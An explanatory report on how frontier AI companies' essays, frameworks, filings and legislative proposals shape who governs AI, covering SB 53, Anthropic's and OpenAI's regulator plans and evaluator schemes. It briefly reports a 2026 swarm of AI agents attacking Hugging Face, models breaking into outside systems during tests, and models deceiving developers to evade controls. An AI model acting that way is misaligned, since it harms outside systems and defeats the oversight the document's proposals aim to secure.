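# How frontier AI companies' public statements affect who governs AI

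## What the companies publish, and what counts as authority

Frontier AI companies build AI models at or near the highest level of capability. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. They also publish a lot about what AI may do to the world and how governments should respond, including essays by chief executives, open letters, testimony to legislatures and proposals for laws. None of these texts is binding by itself. People disagree about whether publishing them nonetheless gives the companies authority over AI governance, which is the rules and institutions through which societies control AI. Most of that debate has taken place in the United States, in 2025 and 2026.

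In June 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for binding regulation of the most capable models in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay on his own website. He wanted independent testers to examine models "above a threshold of compute" (the computing power used in training), the government to be able to block or reverse a release, and companies to report safety incidents "promptly". He did not specify the compute threshold or the reporting deadline. California had set figures for both the previous September. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It requires the developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if the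 incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that fails to report faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation under the *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it.

Amodei went further than SB 53 by asking for a power to stop releases, and the legislative proposal that Anthropic issued with his essay is the natural place for details. Exact definitions can also miss incidents. SB 53 did not cover a 2026 attack by a swarm of OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as Pho reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). One reason may be that the law counts loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the attack hurt no one,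 as Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Nobody can enforce a duty that exists only in an essay, but a looser duty to report "safety incidents" might have covered the attack.

### The texts and what stands behind them

Public statements address the public or lawmakers. Formal policy documents have defined terms, thresholds or duties that a reader can check conduct against. A draft bill counts as a formal document, even though it has no legal force yet, because its wording is exact enough for that check. The table gives the consequences under American law.

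| Text | Who writes it | Who can check it | If the author breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal essay | A chief executive | Any reader, against what is already public | Criticism, lost trust |
| Open letter | A group of signatories, sometimes from rival firms | Any reader, though signatories often promise nothing about their own conduct | Embarrassment at most |
| Testimony | A witness before a legislature | Lawmakers, by questioning | Knowing falsehood is a crime; an unkept promise is not |
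| Company policy paper | The company's policy staff | Any reader, against the company's later lobbying | Criticism |
| Frontier safety framework: which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it does if it finds them | The company | In California, the Attorney General | In California, up to $1 million per violation for large developers |
| System card: a report on one model's abilities, tests and risks | The company, at release | Outside evaluators, as far as the company admits them; officials | In California, the same penalty if summaries that the law requires are missing |
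| Draft bill | Legislators, sometimes working from a company's proposal | Anyone can test the wording | Nothing until enactment |
| Securities filing | The company with its lawyers and bankers | Securities regulators, investors, courts | Lawsuits and enforcement over material misstatements |
| Law | A legislature | The officials whom the law names, and courts | The penalties in the law |

Some of these texts are harder to classify than a table can show. SB 53 forbids a frontier developer to make materially false or misleading statements, in any kind of text, about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. An essay could therefore in principle expose a company to a penalty, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The ban is harder to apply to a promise. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators,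 who are outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to the company. In November he reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that they had begun work. If Anthropic later dropped the practice, his original statement would still have been true when he wrote it, and the essay gives outsiders no right to demand that the evaluators return.

Companies write their own safety frameworks, which the state then enforces against them. SB 53 lists ten subjects that a large developer's framework must address, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, but it lets the developer set those thresholds. The developer may also change the framework, but must publish any material change and a justification for it within 30 days.

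Mostly officials are the ones who can check what developers publish. Incident reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services, and SB 53 exempts them from the state's public records law. Developers may also redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, though they must keep the full text for five years. An Attorney General, unlike a journalist, can compel a developer to hand over what it left out. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) records a subpoena to OpenAI during a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident.

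Securities filings are written for a narrower audience, investors. A company files an S-1 registration statement before it first sells shares to the public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus", but the company has reason to be accurate because it is liable to investors. Nolan found in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) that about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages deal with risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complained that the company had little to tell everyone else about the risks to them, as one would roughly expect of a document written for investors. Filings also give precise facts that essays leave vague.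 For example, Anthropic's co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, while a trust of financially disinterested members elects most of the board.

Voluntary accords fall somewhere between the two families. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed one on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Trump described it as "morally binding" (webindia123, *Trump signs "morally binding" agreement on Super Intelligence with tech czars*, 2026). It creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, 2026), so a reader can do little more than hold the signatories to its terms in public.

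### Influence, authority and legitimacy

Influence means that others listen, while authority is the standing to make decisions that others treat as binding. When Amodei published his policy essay on 11 June 2026, he had influence, because a large audience followed his views on when governments should restrict a model. The US Department of Commerce used its authority the next day, when it required Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). A columnist argues in Fast Company Middle East's *What's up with all the tech titan manifestos?* that executives who command capital and are heard by governments write manifestos because they still need customers, partners and regulators to go along with them.

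Legitimacy is the right to exercise authority, and people can obey an authority that lacks it. The American retailer Walmart has sustainability standards for more than two hundred products, and suppliers must meet them or lose Walmart as a customer. Thousands of suppliers treat the standards as binding, but their compliance does not show whether a retailer has any right to make environmental rules for other firms. One could object that Walmart merely has power, since its suppliers fear losing the contract. Galán and Law, in *The emergence of European private law and the plurality of authority*, distinguish authority from both power and legitimacy, but in a case like Walmart's an observer may struggle to tell whether suppliers accept the rule or comply only because of the threat.

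Agenda-setting is influence over which problems and solutions decision-makers consider. On 26 January 2026, the day Amodei published an earlier essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* (Frazier 2026) assessed its recommendations as a possible guide for state and federal regulation. Amodei, a company executive, had proposed options that legislators were free to adopt or ignore. The authority to decide is separate and doesn't depend on who proposed the ideas. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, used that authority when he vetoed a broader AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed the narrower SB 53 a year later.

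### Private authority

Companies and other non-state bodies can hold authority without holding office. The political scientist Jessica Green studied how this happens in environmental policy. In *Private Rules, Public Goods*, published in The Regulatory Review, she defines private authority as situations in which non-state actors make rules or set standards that others adopt. A safety policy that only the company that wrote it follows does not meet this definition, and neither does an essay that thousands read and nobody acts on.

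Her book, *Rethinking Private Authority* (2014), divides private authority into two forms. The first is delegated authority, which states create when they hand a task to private agents, usually for their expertise or capacity. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, governments let private firms monitor carbon offset projects through the Clean Development Mechanism, and the secretariat of the UN climate convention oversaw those firms. Similarly, the US Securities and Exchange Commission has the legal power to set accounting standards for listed companies but relies on those of a private body, the Financial Accounting Standards Board. Steven Schwarcz, writing on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, calls such delegation "private ordering".

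Private actors gain entrepreneurial authority by writing rules without a mandate and then winning others over through persuasion, pressure or material benefits. Green's example is the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a set of standards for measuring corporate emissions. Two non-governmental organisations created it while governments were still arguing over emissions trading, and it became the standard method. By the time Green wrote, more than 90% of the companies in the S&P 500 share index used private accounting standards to report their emissions.

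Green expects states to delegate authority when powerful states agree and a strong institution can supervise the agents. When those states disagree or the institution is weak, she expects private rule-makers to fill the gap. In her sample of 152 environmental treaties from 1902 to 2002, delegation was persistent but limited, and states kept careful control of their agents. Both forms of authority have counterparts in the AI debate. In one of several plans collected in Axios' *AI's manifesto war*, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body, funded by industry and overseen by the federal government, to test models before release. Its authority would be delegated if the government set it up. Safety frameworks began as entrepreneurial rule-making, because companies adopted them as industry practice before California made them compulsory.

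Green also describes private rule-makers as actors whom others view as legitimate, and the theory chapter of her book, *A Theory of Private Authority*, treats expertise as a main source of that legitimacy. Her claim is about why people consent and leaves open whether experts deserve that consent.

### From the 2023 letters to the 2026 proposals

- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments.
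- May 2023: President Biden met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Sam Altman of OpenAI testified to the Senate. Researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI.
- July to September 2023: Amodei testified to the Senate. Seven companies, then eight more, made voluntary safety commitments, which the White House called "an important bridge to government action".
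- Autumn 2024: Altman published *The Intelligence Age* and Amodei *Machines of Loving Grace*. Newsom vetoed SB 1047.
- September 2025: Newsom signed SB 53. New York and Illinois have since enacted frontier AI laws of their own, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's.
- January 2026: Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, about 20,000 words long by the count in Kahn's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (2026).
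- June 2026: Amodei published *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Anthropic released two policy frameworks with it, one on frontier AI and one on job losses, as The Decoder reported in *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.
- July 2026: Hassabis, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta issued rival proposals within two weeks, according to Axios. More than 1,200 employees of frontier companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking Washington to build international tools for slowing AI development.
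- September 2026: Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Trump and six companies signed the White House accord.
- October 2026: Anthropic filed its S-1.
- 30 November 2026: Amodei published Part 2 of the pacing essay, with five principles for legislation and, as Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026), news of a training delay.

### Four positions

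Company leaders such as Amodei argue that people who build AI see its dangers early and so should warn the public and propose rules. Supporters of shared rule-making want to use that knowledge under public supervision. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report with twelve co-authors, describes SB 53 as a law under which companies design safety practices and government bodies verify them. A third view is that leaders' essays help create the authority they seem only to express, because an executive who writes as a steward of humanity's future teaches readers to treat him as one. Sceptics of the industry think the warnings serve commercial ends, by attracting investment or by steering regulation towards rules that suit the leading firms. These positions can overlap. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes the dangers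 worse but objects to letting the industry police itself. The disagreements are about whether company statements change what governments take up, whether the companies' public words match their formal documents, and who makes the final decision when a company and a state disagree. They are also about whether employees, campaigners and voters can contest the companies' account, and whether knowing more about AI gives anyone a right to decide for others.

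## The companies' case: those who build AI must warn and propose rules

No executive has set out the companies' case as a formal argument, but its parts run through what Dario Amodei and OpenAI published in 2026. At its strongest it goes like this:

1. People who build AI find out what it can do before anyone else does.
2. AI improves faster than legislatures pass laws, so a government that waits until everyone can see a danger will act too late.
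3. Builders who know of a danger and stay silent let the public believe that there is none.
4. Officials need technical knowledge to write workable rules, and much of it sits inside the companies.
5. Elected governments answer to the people who bear the risks, so they should take the final decisions.
6. Builders should therefore warn the public and propose rules, and governments should decide which to adopt.

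In his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues that AI could go from "an amusing toy" to the equivalent of a country of geniuses in the years Congress can take to act. He also rejects the idea, popular in the industry, that AI needs better marketing. He thinks people worry because the risks are real, and he considers it "my duty as an AI leader" to keep describing them. OpenAI is more explicit about who should decide. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), its proposal for a federal law, it wrote that "democratic governments—not private companies acting alone" must ultimately determine the rules.

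AI companies see new capabilities first because they test models that nobody outside has used, but they have been less sure how to respond. In 2024, Amodei had mixed feelings about SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed, partly because he feared that early legislation would fix the wrong requirements in law. He writes that under Anthropic's own voluntary safety policies, requirements that hardly mattered could take up most of the compliance work, while some of the biggest risks were missing. That experience also gives lawmakers a reason to check what he proposes now.

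### From disclosure to a power over training

Anthropic first backed disclosure laws such as SB 53, reasoning that published test results and incident reports would show which stricter rules were worth having. By June 2026 Amodei thought that evidence was available, chiefly because Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had shown that frontier models could threaten banks and critical infrastructure through hacking. He proposed a regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies US aircraft. Testers would look for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three.

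The accompanying *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the figures missing from the essay. Its rules would cover developers that train models using more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The framework adopts California's 15-day reporting deadline and its narrow definition of loss of control. That definition would again have excluded the attack on Hugging Face, though another clause, on models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, might have covered it.

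Anthropic was more hesitant about stopping releases in the framework than Amodei was in the essay. He wrote in bold type that the release of unsafe models "should be blocked or reversed". Under the framework, lawmakers could let an agency fine a developer, forbid further releases until the developer had corrected a violation, or in extreme cases restrict a model already in use. Anthropic also listed ways to restrain the agency. Lawmakers could require it to go to court first. They could also let it act only when testing was missing or inadequate, or when the developer's or evaluator's own assessment had found a significant risk of catastrophe. Under that second limit, the agency could not stop a model merely because its own staff thought it dangerous.

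These restraints fit Amodei's wider view that AI "cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies". He would leave the final decision to a government constrained by courts and fixed criteria. Four of the essay's five parts deal with other matters, including wage insurance for displaced workers and a ban on using fully autonomous weapons inside the United States. A builder's early view of the technology supports these ideas less, because they depend mostly on economics and constitutional law.

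In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei asked the industry to slow down. AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and he worried that this could outrun people's ability to control the results. The Hugging Face attack also alarmed him. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He had seen little sense in slowing AI in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling strong ones. He compared using them for that research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thought that even an extra year or two with current models could greatly reduce the risk.

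His plan had three steps. First, companies would allow embedded evaluators, the only step Anthropic could take on its own. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with governments helping where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, to the extent that it could be verified.

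On 30 November Amodei turned the plan into five principles for legislation. Parekh (2026), who writes the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, summarised them over two issues:

- Companies would assess the risks of a frontier model whenever they began to train it or use it internally, as well as at release.
- Government agencies, or third parties they license, would test models, and the government could block an internal training run as well as a release.
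- Embedded evaluators would become a legal requirement.
- A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
- An agency would set capability thresholds and block models that crossed them without matching gains in safety and security.

Together, the blocking power and the thresholds amount to what Parekh, in the second issue, called "something close to a license to train". In September Amodei had also suggested capping the computing power used for capabilities research, but he came to prefer thresholds because they reward companies for making models safer. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period and postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November until at least January. Amodei called such steps experiments rather than permanent commitments.

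Even if Congress had enacted Anthropic's June framework on the day it appeared, the regulator would have had no power over training in November, when Amodei thought it needed that power. This supports his argument that law lags behind AI. But it also suggests that any company's proposal may be out of date before it becomes law, which is a reason to let an agency revise the rules.

### The race to the top

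Amodei also describes a route to safer AI that needs no legislation, which he calls the race to the top. In Part 2 of the pacing essay, he explains how it works through recruitment. Anthropic adopts some responsible practice, which he labels X. Some job candidates choose Anthropic because of X, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few do, he writes, other companies "become much more interested in X". Customers and the media sometimes have the same effect. Rivals can also copy safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and the public can use its analyses of risk to oversee the industry. In Green's terms, this is a bid for entrepreneurial authority.

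The evidence for the mechanism is mostly Amodei's own experience. He mentions thousands of recruits, but in that account he doesn't name a practice that was copied or a company that copied one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but doubts that it always sends the right signal. Candidates know that Anthropic hires for cultural fit, so they may cite a practice to get the job, which misleads the rival about how much the practice matters.

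A bigger difficulty is speed. Amodei thinks a company does more to improve its rivals' practices when it leads the field, but he admits that its lead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into two races at once, one towards better practices and one towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He thinks this is a bad trade because he considers even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate". Amodei replies in effect that Anthropic's record justifies the trade, and that the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for safety. Neither writer estimates how much sooner dangerous models arrive because of Anthropic, or how much safer they are when they do, and settling the disagreement would require both estimates. Still, Amodei's turn to legislation suggests that he does not expect the race to the top to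 be enough.

### OpenAI's evaluator without a veto

In April 2026, OpenAI released a 13-page paper on economic policy that covered everything "from the tax system to the length of the workday" (Goldman, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, 2026). It proposed a public wealth fund, social programmes that respond quickly to upheaval and faster building of the electricity grid (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era*, 2026). On the paper's launch page, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI called the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" and invited people to challenge them or choose among them "through the democratic process". OpenAI offered research grants of up to $100,000 and had received more than 400 responses by June.

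Critics called the paper a cover for "regulatory nihilism", Goldman reported. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* also expressed wariness of self-interest, but described the paper as more visionary than anything public bodies had produced. Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* concluded that companies can float sweeping ideas that are unlikely to pass "and still claim they warned Washington". This is a weakness in the duty to warn, because a company can fulfil that duty with proposals that require no sacrifice. OpenAI did at least have a plan for getting some of its proposals adopted. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, told Axios that the company was concentrating on the states, and that politicians move quickly once they see where voters stand.

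The framework that OpenAI published on 2 June deals with frontier models directly. It would give the central role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that already tests models by agreement with their developers. Once CAISI had the staff and skills, developers would have to submit their most capable models to it before public release. CAISI would study a model's capabilities and safeguards and recommend changes, but it could not approve or block the release. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed a legal deadline for any reason, including a shortage of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty. Large developers would also hire an independent auditor every year.

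Khan (2026), of the Institute for Security and Technology, reviewed this proposal clause by clause in a markup also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. She found that the evaluation would bind developers only as far as CAISI could keep pace with every frontier release. Several later provisions depend on the term "severe risk", which OpenAI never defined. OpenAI wants Congress to preempt (override) state laws on the same risks once a comprehensive federal framework is in place. Congress could enact preemption quickly, but methods for measuring loss of control or recursive self-improvement do not yet exist. Khan was most concerned that if Congress acted on preemption first, the state laws would be gone before the federal system could work.

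Altman holds a similar position on slowing AI. In the summer he talked with the White House about tools for pacing AI, and he wanted the government to control both the tools and the decisions, according to Axios. When Amodei's September essay appeared, Altman backed safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards, and warned against concentrating AI power in a few hands, Kanchwala reported in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*.

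Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman said less about government in *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on 30 November, hours after Amodei's second pacing essay. They called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A company would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before it passed each new threshold. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), they want AI labs to agree on the limits. Parekh noticed that they named no government role, waiting period or means of enforcement. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, took the essay as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That seems too harsh, because a threshold that a company may not pass without proof is a limit if somebody enforces it, though the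 essay doesn't say who would.

### Huang and Zuckerberg on gatekeepers

Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes the chips most AI companies use, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also accept that builders should advise Washington. But they want it to worry about a different danger, which Axios summed up as a small group of gatekeepers. On 24 July Huang published a letter, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", which Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI signed. Open weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, released so that anyone can download, run and modify it. Huang argued that open models give American developers and cybersecurity defenders more tools. Four days later Zuckerberg presented "personal superintelligence", available to nearly everyone, as a safeguard against a future controlled by a handful of companies and governments.

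Shortly after a Chinese company released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that performed at the frontier, and between Huang's letter and Zuckerberg's essay, Amodei called for mandatory safety testing and for tighter controls on chips and on distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. He did not ask for a blanket ban on open weights, but the power he proposed to reverse a release would do little about a model that thousands of people had already copied. Huang and Zuckerberg offer an answer to the concentration of power, which Amodei also fears, and he offers one to the dangers of a model that nobody can recall, but none of them has a proposal that deals fully with both problems.

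### Who tests, who blocks and who pays

The table compares only the proposals that bear on model releases, so it leaves out OpenAI's April paper. "Not reported" means that press accounts of the proposal's text don't cover the point. The last column follows from how each company makes its money and does not come from the proposals.

| Proposal | Who sets the standard | Who tests | Who can block a release | Who pays | What the author's company could gain or lose |
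|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework, June | Developers write safety frameworks; government sets standards for evaluators | The developer and an independent evaluator | An agency, perhaps only through a court | Government or a pooled industry fund, as options for evaluators | Large rivals would bear the same costs; Anthropic could lose a launch |
| OpenAI's framework, June | Congress, building on state laws, and CAISI | The developer, CAISI and certified assessors | Nobody, though federal agencies would refuse untested models | Congress funds CAISI; developers hire auditors; other costs open | One federal law would replace several state laws; OpenAI would have to publish unwelcome findings |
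| Huang's letter, July | Not reported | Not reported | Nobody, once the weights are public | Not reported | More open models mean more buyers for Nvidia's chips; export controls cut its sales |
| Zuckerberg's essay, July | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Wide access suits Meta's mass audience; restrictions would shrink it |
| Amodei's Part 2, November | An agency | Government or licensed third parties | Government, which could also block training | Not reported | Limits on rivals could protect Anthropic's lead; a regulator could halt its next model |
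| OpenAI's essay, November | AI labs, by agreement | Not reported | Nobody named | Not reported | OpenAI would not have to slow down alone; strict limits would hold back its best models |

The proposals are vaguest about money, which affects how independent the testing is. A developer that hires its own evaluator can look for a lenient one. Anthropic called this "evaluator shopping" and suggested that agencies rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to developers. OpenAI's plan is the most exposed to this problem because developers would choose their annual auditors, although common audit standards would limit it. Industry would also fund Hassabis's standards body. The costs also affect competition. Khan compared OpenAI's tests and audits to a tollbooth that a start-up would meet just as it reached the frontier. Anthropic's revenue and spending thresholds would spare most small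 firms, but not a start-up that spends heavily on research.

Self-interest does not explain everything in the last column. Amodei asked for a power that a regulator could use against Anthropic, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they follow the rules. But as Karpf pointed out, Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it, and a slower race can suit the leader. Parekh noted that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the second pacing essay, but one morning's price is weak evidence of how investors judged the plan.

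### A shared warning and rival remedies

The companies disagree most sharply over whether government should be able to block a dangerous model. Anthropic and Amodei want it to have that power, while OpenAI's June framework leaves the release decision to the developer even after a bad evaluation. OpenAI also wants one national framework for frontier safety, whereas Amodei wants federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states can go further in most areas. On slowing down, Elon Musk of xAI posted "Dario is right" after the September essay, according to Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, and Altman told his employees that OpenAI was considering a slowdown. Hassabis also agreed within hours, Parekh reported, while Huang dissented.

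The builders' early knowledge cannot settle these disputes, because executives on both sides have it. Whether a late evaluation should delay a release depends on how one weighs a delayed product against an unexamined risk, and whether California may be stricter than Congress depends on one's view of federalism. Even people who share Amodei's alarm can reject his remedy. Writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) said in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so the group wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an international agreement. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable.

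The argument therefore supports a duty to inform and gives companies a good reason to publish detailed proposals, but it does not show how a government should choose between Anthropic's veto, OpenAI's deadline and Lifland's pause. All the main texts leave that choice to elected governments at some point, yet a legislature with no expertise of its own could do little more than choose which company to believe. Khan wrote that merely ratifying private companies' proposals would not meet the spirit of a democratic process, and that policymakers would have to learn to develop policy themselves.

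## The case for rule-making shared between companies and the state

A legislature with little expertise of its own can license outside bodies to write and apply the technical rules, and keep the power to decide who holds a licence, rather than just pick a company to believe. In Green's terms, this is delegated authority. Its supporters accept the companies' point that officials lack knowledge and that laws change slowly.

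### Ball's licensed regulators

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball (2025) proposed a detailed plan for sharing rule-making between companies and the state. He doubted that a central government regulator could keep up with AI, and he was wary of leaving the rules to the courts. Tort law lets Americans sue over wrongful injury or loss of property, and Ball expected that if nothing changed, judges and juries with no special knowledge of AI would use it to set the first AI standards, case by case.

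His plan would work like this:

1. A legislature, ideally Congress, sets up a commission. Its members include the heads of agencies that know about AI, along with people whom the President and Congress appoint.
2. The commission licenses private bodies that have technical and legal credibility and are independent of the industry. It should license several, so that they compete.
3. Each body publishes standards for safety and security. A developer that opts in has to meet them, and the body audits it once a year.
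4. In return, nobody can sue the certified developer in tort for harm that other people cause by misusing its models.
5. A developer loses this protection if it is reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the private body withdraws it for breaking the standards.
6. The commission audits the private bodies periodically before renewing their licences. It can revoke the licence of a body that has been negligent, for example by ignoring a developer's breaches.

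Ball defends the liability protection by comparing AI to the telephone network, since victims of phone fraud cannot sue the phone company. Lawmakers could limit the protection, for example to incidents with less than $500 million in property damage. It would cover only what users do with a model, so a developer would still be liable if its own model escaped from testing and harmed strangers. It would have been little help to OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, when their models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests, as Axios reported. Developers worried mainly about such escapes would have less reason to opt in.

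Competing regulators may also attract customers by being lenient. Ball's safeguard is that when a body loses its licence, every developer it certified loses its protection from lawsuits, including those that did nothing wrong. Developers would then have a reason to avoid a lax body that also certifies their careless rivals. But if most of the industry used the same body, the commission might hesitate to revoke its licence, because doing so would expose all the leading developers to lawsuits at once. The commission could not simply tighten the standards itself, since Ball would deny it broad rule-making powers.

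### A market of regulators or a single body

Ball took much of his inspiration from "Regulatory Markets", a 2023 paper by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In the passages that Ball quotes, a government licenses several private regulators, which compete on cost and efficiency. Companies can switch between regulators but must have one. Ball made joining optional so that his scheme would have to compete with ordinary lawsuits, and he regards developers' choices as a kind of market test. But the test would mostly show which system suits developers, and the people whom a misused model might harm would have no say in it.

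In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July 2026, Hassabis proposed a single standards body. It would set benchmark scores above which a model counts as "Frontier-class", and developers would hand over such models for testing up to 30 days before release. Handing over models would be voluntary at first, but once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before it could be deployed in the United States. The body would test for dangerous skills in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs of deception. It would first design the tests with the companies, and later write secret ones so that developers could not train their models to pass. It could also coordinate a slowdown in AI development.

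Hassabis hoped to have the body running before the end of the year, with a majority of independent members on its board, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) contrasted his plan with Amodei's for a federal agency that would have the power to block releases from the day it opened. Fortune (2026) reported that several executives, including Satya Nadella and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft, endorsed Hassabis's idea within a week.

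Hassabis modelled his proposed body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that regulates American stockbrokers. According to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026), FINRA writes and enforces rules, watches the markets for manipulation and insider trading, licenses professionals and resolves disputes. Members' fees fund FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it. Federal law requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong to FINRA, so they can't leave if its rules become strict. During the voluntary phase of Hassabis's proposal, AI companies could leave.

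| Scheme | Where the private body gets its power | Must companies take part? | Who pays | What a company risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's framework | A licence from a public commission | No | Not specified, though the bodies compete partly on cost | Loss of its protection from lawsuits |
| Regulatory markets | A government licence | Yes, but they choose their regulator | The companies, as customers | Penalties from the regulator |
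| Hassabis's standards body | Federal oversight, in a legal form still to be settled | Not at first | Mostly industry | Exclusion from the US market, once the tests are compulsory |
| FINRA | Federal law, under the SEC | Yes, for most brokers who deal with the public | Members, through fees | Fines, suspension or expulsion |

FINRA also has thousands of member firms, while only a handful of companies build frontier models, so each would pay a large share of a standards body's budget and could seriously harm it by withholding the money. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, compare industry funding to bond issuers paying the agencies that rated their bonds, an arrangement that undermined public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA addresses this problem by having more public members than industry members on its board. Nguyen and her co-authors think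 this may not be enough, because the public members can develop conflicts of interest of their own. They also point out that there is no settled science for testing frontier models, so a new body's early verdicts would deserve only provisional confidence.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Embedded evaluators put part of this idea into practice before any law requires it. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), published six days after Amodei's September pledge, these evaluators are meant to be able to observe a model during training, follow decisions about how to build and deploy it, and speak directly to employees. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, had begun to receive such access. The team had six members, with company equipment and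 workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR may publish its conclusions without Anthropic's approval, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but Anthropic can require it to remove sensitive information.

The two evaluators are funded differently. METR relies on donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies, although they give it significant free use of their models. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier companies. Accenture is a consultancy that helps businesses and governments deploy AI. It and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic says that an evaluator should hold no shares in the company it evaluates and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR comes closer to that standard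 than Accenture, which is Anthropic's business partner. Anthropic acknowledged that nobody has settled how to fund this work, what evaluators should see or how they should report.

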